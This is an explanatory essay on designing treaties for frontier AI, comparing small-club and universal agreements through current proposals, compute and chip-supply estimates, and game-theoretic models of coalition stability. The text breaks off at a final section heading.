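# Small-Group Treaties versus Universal Agreements for Frontier AI

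## Clubs, universal treaties and the proposals for frontier AI

Frontier AI means the most capable AI systems at a given time. A treaty on frontier AI would limit or govern how states and their companies build such systems. Its drafters would have to decide early whether to write it for the few states able to train these systems or for every state. A club treaty (diplomats also say "minilateral") is an agreement among a small number of states, chosen for their capability or their alignment with one another. A universal agreement is open to any state and aims to have every state join. As of early December 2026, the leading AI states have no binding treaty on frontier AI with one another, so claims about how one would work rest on proposals, economic models of coalitions and the record of treaties in other fields.

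### How a state becomes bound

A treaty binds only the states that consent to it, and for most treaties with many members, states consent in two steps. A government first signs the finished text. This signals that the state intends to join and, under the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, obliges it not to defeat the treaty's purpose before it ratifies. The state then ratifies the treaty by completing whatever its own constitution requires and formally declaring itself bound. In the United States, ratification requires the consent of two thirds of the senators present, and presidents have signed a fair number of treaties that the country never ratified.

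The treaty also has to enter into force, on a condition that the drafters choose. A careless choice can keep it from taking effect. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 is still not in force because it needs ratification by 44 named states, and some of them have never ratified it. Once a treaty is in force, the states that have consented to it are its parties. The treaty by itself places no duties on non-parties.

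A state that did not originally sign a treaty can join later by accession, a single act with the same legal effect as signature and ratification together. Accession is open if any state may use it, invitation-only if the members choose whom to admit, and conditional if a newcomer must first meet stated conditions. The founding states, which negotiate the text and accept it from the start, set that rule. An agreement can therefore begin as a club and still let every other state join later, and most of the AI proposals are hybrids of this sort.

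### Why restraint invites free-riding

When a state restrains dangerous AI, its companies give up revenue and its armed forces may give up an advantage, but the added safety benefits everyone, including states that gave up nothing. Free-riding means enjoying that safety without sharing the burden.

Suppose each of ten states loses 3 by restraining itself, and each one's restraint is worth 1 to every state in the group, including itself. If all ten restrain themselves, each ends up with 10 minus 3, or 7. If one drops out, it gets 9 and the other nine get 6 each. Every state has the same reason to drop out, but if they all do, they all get zero. With *n* states, a loss of *c* to each state that restrains itself, and a benefit of *b* to every state from each act of restraint, the same problem arises whenever *b* < *c* < *nb*.

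This arithmetic suits harms that add up. If one fewer reckless developer means somewhat fewer AI-assisted cyberattacks, everyone is somewhat safer. The arithmetic suits the risk of human extinction less well. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) define artificial superintelligence as AI substantially smarter than people at all cognitive tasks. They argue that a halt works only if it extends to all countries, since anyone who continues will eventually build it. On that view, the states in the ten-state example benefit only if all ten restrain themselves, and a state that drops out loses its own share of the benefit too.

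A government that believed this would not want to free-ride. It would still want assurance about the other nine, since some of them might doubt the danger and see only the benefit of being first. How much free-riding a treaty has to suppress therefore depends partly on what governments believe about the risk, and a participation clause can do little to change those beliefs.

### Who would found an agreement, and who could join

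Two countries, the United States and China, have frontier capability in late 2026, meaning they can train models at or near the level of the best in the world. The strongest public models come from the American companies Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, and the best Chinese models trail them by some months. Chips are China's weak point. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described Chinese chipmaking as "probably many years behind", according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Firms elsewhere, such as Mistral AI in France and Cohere in Canada, train their own large models below the frontier.

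The MIRI draft of November 2025 would make the United States and China the first members of an Executive Council that governs the agreement. The council could later add other states with significant power or particular leverage over AI development. Scher and colleagues want to keep the council small because an agreement is easier to adapt when fewer parties have to approve a change. The coalition would meanwhile grow to include as many countries as possible, so most members would be bound by rules that a very small number of governments could amend.

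The draft needs those other members because its rules cover much more than frontier AI development. It would ban training runs that use more than 10^24 arithmetic operations (FLOP) and require approval and monitoring for runs between 10^22 and 10^24. DeepSeek-R1, an existing Chinese model, took roughly 4 × 10^24 FLOP to train. The draft would also forbid anyone to keep more than the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100 chips outside monitored facilities. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so a country with no notable AI company could easily hold that many. Scher and colleagues concede that the political will for this does not yet exist, and they offer a staged version that builds up to the full agreement.

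In June 2026 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, proposed a different set of founders in *Policy on the AI Exponential*. He calls for a coalition that begins with ideologically aligned democracies and then welcomes less aligned countries that are willing to meet its standards in exchange for the benefits of membership. He writes, "Ideally, the entire world would eventually join." In treaty terms this is conditional accession, and some of the conditions are political, since members would have to reject AI-powered repression and keep safeguards for civil liberties. Each nation would retain full authority over its own affairs, and the essay includes no council or voting rule, so it isn't clear who would judge whether an applicant had met the standards. The essay also doesn't state that the coalition would rest on a binding treaty.

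Both designs are meant to include nearly every state eventually. They differ over whether China joins at the start, because their purposes differ. A halt fails if either of the two frontier states stays out, so it needs China from the start. Amodei's coalition would continue building AI, with mandatory testing, and would try to keep democracies ahead while denying chips to adversaries, so admitting a rival at the start would defeat much of its purpose.

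A third proposal assumes that neither superpower will cooperate at first. Middle powers, states that can neither compete seriously at the frontier nor make a superpower stop, would sign a binding agreement to prevent anyone from developing superintelligence. It would take effect once its signatories held at least 20% of both the world's GDP and its population. This threshold is meant to let early signatories show their willingness publicly without incurring losses or antagonising a superpower while the group is still too weak to have an effect. After that, trade penalties would push the remaining states to join, including the superpowers. The members would agree on the red lines and the response to each breach in advance, so that they all act at the same time. A small group would found the agreement, but it is intended to become universal and to be used with a verification system such as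 the one in the MIRI draft.

*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) proposes a Conditional AI Safety Treaty, which would set a compute threshold above which developers would face audits of their models, information security and governance. An international network of AI safety institutes, the government bodies that test advanced models, would oversee the audits and could pause development if the risks were unacceptable. When the paper was written, such institutes or similar bodies existed in the UK, the US, the EU, Japan, Singapore, France and Canada. China is not on that list, so a network built only from these bodies would have had authority in the US but not in China, the other frontier state.

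Other proposals start with all UN member states rather than a small group. *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026), a joint statement by government leaders, asks member states to explore an institution that could set standards, make verification possible and bring states together when AI crosses capability thresholds. It does not specify voting rules or membership. Some academic drafts are more specific. In one by Miotti and Wasil, which Scholefield and colleagues review, the states parties would meet in Geneva at least once a year to reconsider the compute threshold.

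| Proposal | Who founds it | Who may join later | Who decides |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MIRI draft (Scher and colleagues) | United States and China | As many states as possible | An Executive Council of the two, which can expand |
| Coalition of democracies (Amodei) | Ideologically aligned democracies | States that meet its standards, ideally all | Each state for itself, with coordination |
| Middle-power agreement | States with 20% of world GDP and 20% of population | All states, superpowers included | Members together, with responses fixed in advance |
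| Conditional AI Safety Treaty (Scholefield and colleagues) | By implication, states with an AI safety institute | By implication, states whose institutes enter the network | The network of institutes, which can pause development |
| UN institution (September 2026 call) | UN member states | All UN members | Left to the UN's members |

The compute threshold partly determines which states a treaty needs as members, even where nobody intends it to. The proposals that Scholefield and colleagues review set it between 10^21 FLOP (Miotti and Wasil) and 10^25 FLOP (the campaign group PauseAI). If an H100 sustains about 4 × 10^14 operations a second, sixteen of them would reach the lower threshold in about two days and the higher one in around fifty years. A treaty with the higher threshold could therefore start with a handful of states and still cover nearly all the regulated activity. At the lower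 threshold, almost any state with a computing centre would have activity to restrict, and a club of two or three would leave most of it outside the treaty.

### Where things stand in December 2026

The two frontier states have so far only held talks. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) cites China's commerce ministry as saying that they held a first dialogue on AI in September, during their regular trade consultations. They agreed to make the dialogue a standing one when Xi Jinping made a state visit to Washington later that month. According to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026), it would cover the risks and benefits of AI, the next round would be in November, and the two sides would set up a communication channel for AI incidents. The White House's account matched, except that it used "super intelligence", President Trump's preferred term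 for AI. Berkowitz (2026) pointed out in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it was not clear which incidents would be serious enough for the channel, or what each side would have to tell the other.

玉渊谭天's *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, a commentary from an account tied to China's state broadcaster, called on the United States and China to use their November AI dialogue to agree on what counts as a major risk, which incidents a state must report, how fast, and what happens if it doesn't. It also called for more countries to be heard. On the American side, Bessent expected the two sides to share testing methods and create a direct alert channel, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

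It is unclear whether the November round of the dialogue took place. Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) quoted Xi's call for closer coordination against AI security risks. But AsiaOne's report of Bessent's remarks does not mention a session of the dialogue, and Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), a column published five days after the summit, still described the next round as scheduled for November. The column also makes the fair point that the incident channel helps only after something has gone wrong. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

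None of this is a treaty yet, so it has no accession rule. The rivalry between the US and China also continues. In the week of the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese firms rent in data centres abroad.

Separately, a much larger group of states has backed the September call, which President Alexander Stubb of Finland and Prime Minister Jonas Gahr Støre of Norway launched on 21 September. *Presidentti Stubb ja Norjan pääministeri* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026) reports 22 leaders from 20 countries. The list of names matches that count, since Finland's president and prime minister both signed and Ursula von der Leyen signed for the European Commission. A day later, *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026) gave the number as 21 countries. Another state may have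 joined overnight, since the statement is open to further leaders, or someone may have counted Finland twice. The United States, China, the UK, France, Japan and India had not signed. The British prime minister, Andy Burnham, had said that week that he wanted to broker a global AI agreement during the UK's coming G20 presidency.

France then brought together signatories for its own declaration, the Paris Call of 9 November. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists six governments: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Norway and the Netherlands. All but France had already backed the September call. This time ten companies also signed, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft, so some frontier firms have signed a text that their own government has not. The signatories promise a common framework for evaluating frontier models and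 will publish non-sensitive findings. The published versions differ on verification. Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), the host's version, lists it among the areas that urgently need results, but the Canadian copy of the same sentence omits it.

Both statements are political declarations, which a government can endorse without ratifying anything and drop without breaking international law. Their signatories give some idea of how far off the middle-power threshold is. The 20 countries behind the September call have roughly 490 million people, about 6% of the world's population, while the agreement would need 20%. They come much closer on GDP, with about 15%. Adding more rich democracies would soon meet the GDP test but barely raise the population share. India, which signed neither statement, alone has nearly 18% of the world's people.

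## Finding the states that could defeat the agreement from outside

Shares of population and GDP measure the size of a group of states, but they don't show which states' absence would defeat an agreement. A country with hundreds of millions of people may have no laboratory near the frontier, while a country of a few million could host a frontier laboratory's data centres. Drafters need to know which outside states could continue the work that members stop, and how soon they could do so.

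### Leakage and time

When one group of countries taxes carbon, some of its steelmaking moves abroad, and its lower demand for oil makes oil cheaper for everyone else. Both effects raise emissions outside the group. Climate economists measure how far this undoes the members' restraint by calculating leakage, which is the extra emissions outside the group divided by the reduction inside it. If members cut 100 tonnes and outsiders emit 15 more as a result, leakage is 15%. In most economic models, carbon leakage is between about 5% and 25%, so most of a climate club's reduction remains.

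The leakage ratio is a poor guide to a danger that one AI model can create. Suppose the United States and China cancel 100 large training runs and a third country carries out one extra run. Leakage is 1%, but the treaty has failed if that run produces the system the members feared. The ratio also misses the danger from an outsider that doesn't change its behaviour. A country that continues its own programme adds no extra activity, so leakage is zero even if that programme produces the same system.

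For AI, the better measure is how long the best outsider would take to reach the level that the members gave up. If the outsider keeps its old pace, that time equals its current lag. However, its pace could well change. It learns from the leaders' published research and models, so it would slow down once the leaders stopped, but the chips, money and engineers idled by the halt would speed it up.

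Scher and colleagues estimate that an American pause might last about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) assumes an American lead of around seven months, which is also the average since 2023 according to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI capabilities and chips. The lead has varied between four and 14 months.

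Stanford University's 2026 AI Index takes a different view. Business Today (2026) quotes it as finding that the gap has "effectively closed", with the best American model only 2.7% ahead in March. The two findings conflict less than they seem to. Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one index, on which the best score stood at about 150 in late 2025 and has been rising by 14 points a year. A seven-month lead on that index is only about 5%. Chinese developers have kept up since. In July 2026 Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3, which ranked third on one independent index, behind two American models, according to scaling01 (2026), in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*

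If China joined the halt too, Scher and colleagues think the next-closest actor would catch up "likely in a couple of years". They add that nobody knows how far the current frontier is from superintelligence, so this estimate is the time needed to catch up, not the time until a disaster. Epoch AI's scores allow a rough check. Mistral Medium 3, released by the French company Mistral in May 2025, scored 134.9, a level that OpenAI's o1-mini had passed eight months earlier. The margin of error is wide, and at the low end of it the French model only matches GPT-4, which was then 26 months old. A lag of a couple of years is therefore possible, but at the optimistic end of the range.

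### Where the computing power is

Computing power, or compute, is very unevenly distributed. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates from customs records that 72% of the AI compute added since 2022 ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including chips China makes itself. *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (何, 2026) reports that the American share of new compute rose to 78% in the first half of 2026. China holds about 18% of the world's AI chips by number, but many of them are less powerful.

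Computing power is usually measured in H100-equivalents, each equal to the power of one Nvidia H100 chip. Stanford HAI (2026) puts the world total at 17.1 million. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* gives two estimates for China, 2.7 million and 2.8 million. Either would be about 16% of the Stanford total, well above Epoch AI's figure of 10%. The gap is partly because the 2.7 million estimate includes Western chips that Chinese firms use through the cloud.

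Countries other than the United States and China have far less computing capacity. In an October 2025 count of known computing clusters, the other six G7 countries together had about a third of China's capacity. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* assumes that by 2031 Europe will own around 5% of the world's compute, and countries outside Europe, China and the United States around 11%. Epoch AI estimates that five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. Because Washington can regulate these companies, American membership would give a treaty some control over their data centres in countries that had not joined.

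### How the restricted work gets out

A developer barred by a treaty from building in one country can try to build in another. Finke notes that the fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took about four months, and that the fastest planned one at gigawatt scale would take 12 months. On this basis, Finke recommends that members be able to withdraw on four months' notice, so that they can respond if an outsider obtains enough chips to rival them. Under the Vienna Convention, a fundamental change of circumstances can also justify leaving a treaty, and Finke thinks an outsider with a realistic chance of overtaking the members would probably qualify. But this ground applies only if the parties did not foresee the change. Drafters who are already aware of the risk have foreseen it, so they would do better to write an explicit withdrawal clause.

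The move abroad also needs chips. The MIRI draft would require 14 days' notice and approval for every transfer of AI chips, with a presumption against sending any to a non-party.

A firm outside the treaty can avoid shipping chips altogether by renting them in a member's data centre and training a model over the internet. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* estimates that Chinese firms could be renting between 670,000 and 9 million H100-equivalents. The range is wide because cloud companies don't publish the figure. Epoch AI finds that most AI compute probably doesn't go to frontier developers, so there is plenty to rent. Members can close this channel more easily than the others because the chips are on their own territory. The MIRI draft would let non-parties keep renting under monitoring, and Scher and colleagues suggest a ban on remote access if that proves too lax.

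Smuggling is harder to stop. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, despite American export controls. The median estimate of 660,000 would be about a third of all the compute in China. Indictments and press investigations alone account for nearly 300,000. Trade statistics also suggest smuggling. Juniewicz's *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* found that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024–25, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports. A treaty that included China would remove the smugglers' biggest known customer. Any remaining customer would probably want far fewer chips, and small shipments are easier to hide.

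Nobody can recall a model once its developer has published the weights, the numbers that the model learns in training. Anyone who downloads them can run the model and train it further. Since January 2026, the best models with published weights have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months. By mid-2025, developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10^24 FLOP, and many of these are public. The MIRI draft would cap further training of such models at 10^23 FLOP, but the cap wouldn't bind a state outside the agreement, which could start from the best published model instead of from scratch.

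Outsiders can also copy a model they can't download by asking it a very large number of questions and training their own model on the answers, a technique known as distillation. This works only while they have access to the better model. Scher and colleagues mention cutting off non-parties' access here too, though a customer inside a member state could still pass the answers on.

Scher and colleagues think that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for frontier work, and a halt would leave many of them looking for other work. Abecassis, Barry and colleagues (2025), in *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development*, report that 87 of the 100 most-cited machine-learning researchers come from or work in countries other than the United States and China. (This is Adrien Abecassis of the Paris Peace Forum, not the David Abecassis who co-wrote the MIRI draft.) The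 count is generous, since it would include a Canadian who has spent a whole career in California, but it suggests that many leading researchers could work outside those two countries.

### How the list grows

MIRI's numbers suggest that a state outside the agreement could carry out a training run large enough to be banned with about $50 million worth of chips. Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 H100s take 7.3 days to perform 10^22 operations, using low-precision arithmetic at half their peak speed. The draft's ban begins at 10^24 FLOP, which would take 1,600 chips the same time, and the chips are priced at $500,000 for 16. The assumed speed is optimistic, but at a more cautious 4 × 10^14 operations a second per chip, the run would still take only 18 days.

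Better training methods reduce the compute needed for a given capability. Scher and colleagues use a threefold fall each year, a rate that Ho and colleagues estimated in 2024. If a capability takes *C* operations today and the requirement falls by a factor of *r* each year, it takes *C*/*r*^*t* after *t* years. With *r* = 3, the requirement falls by a factor of 81 in four years, from 10^24 to about 1.2 × 10^22 FLOP.

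However, a model trained with 10^24 FLOP is well below the frontier. Epoch AI speculatively estimates that Grok 4, a leading American model from July 2025, was trained with 5 × 10^26 FLOP. The table applies the same assumptions to both amounts of compute and uses 2025 chip prices.

| Years after the halt | FLOP for what takes 10^24 today | H100s to do that in about a week | H100s to match Grok 4 in about two months |
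| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 10^24 | 1,600 ($50 million) | 100,000 ($3.1 billion) |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10^23 | 530 ($17 million) | 33,000 ($1 billion) |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10^23 | 180 ($5.6 million) | 11,000 ($350 million) |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10^22 | 60 ($1.9 million) | 3,700 ($120 million) |
| 4 | 1.2 × 10^22 | 20 ($0.6 million) | 1,200 ($39 million) |

At the start, only a superpower or a group of rich states could match Grok 4. Two years later, it would take less than half of Jupiter, a German public supercomputer with 24,000 chips. After four years, almost any government and many companies could afford it, so nearly every state would have to be inside the agreement. By then the smaller run would be nearly undetectable. Sixteen H100s, which the draft would let anyone keep without monitoring, could finish it in nine days. About two months later, the run would need less than 10^22 FLOP, the level below which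 the draft doesn't require approval even inside member states.

All this depends on the threefold rate, which is uncertain. Epoch AI's data on individual models give a rough test. GPT-4 took about 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP in 2023 and scored 126 on the capabilities index. Two years later a version of DeepSeek-V3 scored 137 with about a sixth of the compute. That implies that the compute needed for a given score fell at least 2.5-fold a year, and faster if one allows for DeepSeek-V3's higher score. But single pairs of models can mislead badly. DeepSeek-R1 and Grok 3 came out within a month of each other in early 2025 with almost the same score, though Grok 3 had used nearly 90 times as much compute. A more recent comparison suggests that progress has not slowed. Stanford HAI reports that OLMo 3.1 Think, a small open model, matches Grok 4 on several benchmarks with nearly 90 times fewer parameters (the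 individual numbers that make up its weights). This doesn't yield an annual rate, because it covers only some benchmarks and parameters are only one part of training compute.

The conclusion does not depend much on the rate chosen. A hundredfold fall takes 6.6 years at twofold a year, 4.2 years at threefold and two years at tenfold. MIRI wants a halt that could last for decades, and a fixed compute limit would not hold that long at any of these rates.

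The compute requirement would fall more slowly during a halt if the ban on research worked. Most frontier research takes place in the two countries that would stop, and the MIRI draft bans research into better training methods as well as large training runs. But one discovery can be worth years of ordinary progress. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind current language models, cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.2 on its own. A country outside the treaty could make the next such discovery, and members might get little warning.

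### Could outsiders get the chips?

A government could easily afford 1,600 chips, but it might struggle to find a seller. Nvidia designs most AI chips. TSMC, a Taiwanese company, makes almost all the leading ones, using machines that only the Dutch company ASML can build. Two or three companies supply most of the high-bandwidth memory that the chips need. If the states that host these firms all joined the agreement, a state outside it would have to recreate the whole supply chain.

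China's experience suggests how hard that is. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will produce less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026, and its share could drop to around 1% by 2028 without foreign memory. Its data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has about 7% of the capacity of the world's largest, in Tennessee. If China, with a large chip industry and a determined government, can't close the gap, a third country starting from nothing has little chance.

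This is a good argument about new chips, and it means few states could build at the scale of today's frontier within the first two or three years. It is much weaker for the millions of chips already sold. The 1,600 chips in the example are fewer than one in 10,000 of the world's stock, and Epoch AI's median estimate of the number smuggled is about 400 times as high. Better training methods also make a small diverted batch more useful each year. Concentrated supply therefore only delays the growth of the list of states, and only if the treaty also tracks existing chips.

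The Netherlands, South Korea and Japan would also have to join at the start because they could supply anyone who continued frontier development, even if they never trained a frontier model themselves. Members could also deny chips to outsiders to press them to join. Taiwan matters most, but China would be very unlikely to accept it as a party. Scher and colleagues suggest copying Taiwan's position under the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Taiwan is not a party, but it considers itself bound by the treaty's principles and admits international inspectors under an agreement with the United States and the International Atomic Energy Agency.

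### The case of the bridge powers

The most likely challenger to a halt by the two superpowers might be a group of countries friendly to them. In a memo hosted by the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, Abecassis and colleagues use the term "bridge powers" for countries that have substantial AI talent and infrastructure but can't sustain frontier development alone. They argue that such countries could produce frontier models within a few years by pooling chips, researchers and data. The European Union plans five "gigafactories" by 2027, each with more than 100,000 AI chips. Under MIRI's assumptions, one gigafactory could repeat Grok 4's training run in about two months.

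This is optimistic as a forecast of who will compete as the frontier advances. The memo projects that a leading training run will cost $6.6 billion in 2028, up from about $0.5 billion in 2025, and that the cluster for it will cost more than $20 billion. Abecassis and colleagues accept that the partnership would probably need significantly more investment to keep up. They also assume in a note that it could continue to buy advanced hardware, much of it from American companies. The American supply would end if the United States joined a treaty that banned sales to non-parties.

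The claim is more convincing if the leaders have stopped. The level the partnership has to reach would no longer be rising, and the halt would free researchers whom it wants to "call home". Chips delivered before the treaty began would keep working. The motive would also be stronger, because the main concern in the memo is dependence on two foreign powers, and many governments would see a treaty run by those same two powers as further dependence. But the bridge powers are mostly American allies and already inclined towards AI agreements, so they may be among the easiest states to bring in. Finke expects the members to press every state able to host frontier development to sign, and expects that all of them probably would.

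A halt would thus need perhaps one or two dozen governments from the start: the two superpowers, the states that control the chip supply, and the richer countries with laboratories, large data centres or both. Transit countries such as Malaysia would have to join or at least police their ports. If training methods keep improving at roughly the present rate, the members would then have between two and six years to bring in nearly everyone else. Amodei's coalition, which would keep building frontier AI, mainly has to stay ahead of China, and for that it needs the chip-supplying states much more than it needs the rest of the world.

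## Predicting how many states will join and stay

No authority can force a government to join a halt or stay in one. Since the early 1990s, economists have modelled how many states would voluntarily join an environmental treaty and stay in it. Their best-known answer is three, but it rests on assumptions that often fail for frontier AI, and the number changes a great deal when they do.

### Why the basic model stops at three

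An agreement passes the stability test if no member would gain by leaving and no outsider would gain by joining. It is then self-enforcing, meaning that it holds without an outside authority to compel anyone. The test comes from a 1983 paper by d'Aspremont and colleagues on price-fixing cartels. Cartel members hold back output to keep the price up, while a firm outside gets the high price and sells as much as it likes. States have the same temptation to stay outside an agreement when its members' restraint benefits every state. *Strategies for the international protection of the environment* (Carraro and Siniscalco, 1993) found that stable coalitions tend to include only a fraction of the negotiating countries. *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* (Barrett, 1994) found that self-enforcing agreements achieve little when many countries share the problem.

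In the model, each state first decides whether to join. The members then set their efforts jointly to maximise their combined payoff, and each outsider sets its own. With *N* identical states, a state that makes an effort *q* when total effort is *Q* gets

*bQ* − *cq*²/2

Each unit of effort is worth *b* to every state, no matter which state makes it, and each additional unit costs a state more than the last. For AI, effort could be the amount of risky development a state gives up.

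An outsider stops where one more unit would cost as much as it brings in, at *q* = *b*/*c*. The members of a coalition of *k* states count the benefit to all *k* of them, so each chooses *kb*/*c*. Putting these efforts into the payoff gives, in units of *b*²/*c*:

- for each member, *N* − *k* + *k*²/2
- for each outsider, *N* − *k* + *k*² − 1/2

A member that leaves becomes an outsider to a coalition of *k* − 1 and gains (*k* − 1)(*k* − 3)/2. This gain is positive whenever *k* is greater than three, so members want to stay only in coalitions of three or fewer. *N* cancels out, so the limit is the same for ten states as for 190. The table shows this calculation for ten states with *b* = *c* = 1.

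| Members | Each member gets | It would get by leaving | Each outsider gets |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | – | – | 9.5 |
| 2 | 10 | 9.5 | 11.5 |
| 3 | 11.5 | 11.5 | 15.5 |
| 4 | 14 | 15.5 | 21.5 |
| 5 | 17.5 | 21.5 | 29.5 |
| 8 | 34 | 51.5 | 65.5 |
| 10 | 50 | 81.5 | – |

The club of three is barely stable, because a member gets a payoff of 11.5 whether it stays or leaves. The club raises the ten states' combined payoff by only 48, compared with 405 under full cooperation, and 42 of that 48 goes to the seven states outside the club.

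The number three follows from this payoff function. Barrett (2013), in *Climate treaties and approaching catastrophes*, notes that other cost and benefit curves can support full membership, but only where full cooperation would hardly differ from what states would do anyway. The function also leaves out leakage, because outsiders choose *b*/*c* whatever the members do. Carraro and Marchiori (2004), in *Endogenous Strategic Issue Linkage in International Negotiations*, point out that leakage makes free-riding even more attractive. A developer outside an AI halt would have an obvious reason to develop faster, since it could take the lead.

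### Unequal states and side payments

The assumption that states are identical is a poor fit for a field in which two countries have frontier capability. Suppose there are only two states, one valuing each unit of effort at *b*₁ and the other at *b*₂. If they form a club, each makes an effort of (*b*₁ + *b*₂)/*c*. The state with the lower value gains only if the other's value is less than √2 (about 1.4) times its own. With values of 1 and 2, and *c* = 1, the less concerned state loses 1 by joining and the more concerned one gains 3.5. Even a club of two then fails unless the more concerned state pays the other between 1 and 3.5.

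Payments work less well on free-riders. In the ten-state example, a club of three could bring in a fourth state by paying it 1.5, with each member contributing 0.5. Each of the three would then end up with 13.5 instead of 11.5. But any of them could now get 15.5 by leaving, so the deal holds only if the three have committed to staying. Carraro and Siniscalco found that payments combined with commitment can sometimes bring in every country. In this example, however, three committed states would pay for only two more members, because a sixth would cost them more than it brought in. Finke recommends letting members leave a treaty on four months' notice, which provides very little commitment.

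*Game Theoretic Research on the Design of International Environmental Agreements* (Finus, 2008) reports results from a climate model with 12 unequal world regions. Full cooperation would triple global welfare, from about $2 trillion to $6 trillion over a century. With open membership and no payments, however, no coalition was stable. China, for example, could cut emissions cheaply, so an efficient treaty would require large cuts there, though China would benefit little. The best payment scheme, which divided the gains in proportion to emissions, sustained a coalition of the United States, China, Eastern Europe and the energy exporters, and captured about 36% of the possible gain. Schemes based on fairness, such as equal shares or shares by population, captured 13% at most.

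Letting members veto applicants also helped. Without a veto, some regions would have joined a coalition to benefit from its work while contributing little, and the disadvantaged members would then have left. When Finus allowed vetoes and several separate agreements at once, the best outcome captured 12% of the possible gain without any payments. Vetoes are useful for a club that shares out a burden, but they would not help a halt, because an excluded state with frontier capability would be free to continue.

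### When others would follow a leaver out

A state that leaves the full club of ten would get 81.5 only if the other nine continued to cooperate. A farsighted state would consider how many others would leave after it. If one state left a club of five, the remaining four would soon lose another member and settle at three. A member of the five that foresees this stays, because it gets 17.5 inside the club and would get only 15.5 outside a club of three. By the same reasoning, a club of eight holds because one exit would eventually bring it down to five. The full club of ten still fails, because one exit would bring it down only to eight, and the state that left first would get 65.5 instead of 50.

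In this example, foresight raises the size of the largest stable club from three to eight. Carraro and Siniscalco (1997) note in *International Environmental Agreements* that full membership can be stable among farsighted states, but not under a closely related assumption about how the others react. The argument also does not account for time. A state that restarted frontier development could gain a decisive lead before the other exits happened.

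The opposite extreme is to assume that the whole agreement collapses as soon as any member leaves. Any coalition that leaves its members better off than no agreement is then stable, including the full ten. Tulkens (1997), in *Co-operation vs. Free Riding in International Environmental Affairs*, contrasts economists who expect small coalitions with those who think a grand coalition can hold. Finus objects that grand-coalition theories assume such a strong punishment for leaving that they cannot explain why global cooperation so often fails. This objection seems right when a smaller state leaves, since the others would probably carry on and press it to return. But if either the United States or China resumed frontier development, the other would hardly stay in the halt.

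Drafters can also include a minimum-participation rule, which prevents the treaty from taking effect until enough states have ratified it. Almost all environmental treaties have one, according to *Endogenous Minimum Participation in International Environmental Agreements* (2015). If the rule requires all ten states to ratify, each chooses between 50 with the treaty and 9.5 without it, so each ratifies.

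In *Endogenous minimum participation in international environmental treaties*, Carraro, Marchiori and Oreffice (2009) let the states choose the minimum number of members as part of the game, and the result is a partial coalition that the rule holds together. In an earlier version (Carraro, Marchiori and Oreffice, 2003), they use this to explain why countries often accept such a rule without intending to sign the treaty. In the ten-state example, a minimum of six gives each member 22 and each outsider 39.5. Both are well above 9.5, so even the four states that plan to stay out have reason to support the rule.

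The threat to abandon the treaty may not be credible. If nine states ratify and the tenth refuses, the nine can let the treaty lapse and get 9.5 each, or go ahead without the tenth and get 41.5 each. The tenth state can work this out too, so it may not believe the threat. The threat is much more credible when the missing state would make the treaty worthless, as a halt would be without the United States or China. The thresholds in the middle-power agreement protect its early signatories in a similar way. Once the group was well past 20% of GDP and population, though, one exit would not trigger a suspension.

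### Benefits that only members enjoy

Suppose membership also brings a benefit *g* that outsiders can't get. With *b* = *c* = 1, a club of *k* members stays together if *g* is at least (*k* − 1)(*k* − 3)/2. A benefit of 4 is enough to keep five members in. Keeping all ten states in requires a benefit of 31.5, more than three times what a state gets with no agreement.

Carraro and Siniscalco suggest cooperation on technology as such a benefit. But they note that a technological edge over competitors shrinks as more states share it, so members may eventually turn away states that want to join. This could happen with AI, because privileged access to chips or models would be worth more to each of five allies than to each of 150 countries. Members of a club built on such access may therefore lose interest in making it universal.

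Amodei's coalition would rely on benefits of this kind. Scholefield and colleagues list others from earlier proposals, including a joint research laboratory and a share of AI resources for states behind the frontier. Under one proposal, an international body would certify states, and certified states would have to restrict trade in AI products with uncertified ones. These restrictions would make staying out more costly, as tariffs do in William Nordhaus's model of a climate club.

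### When one defector is enough

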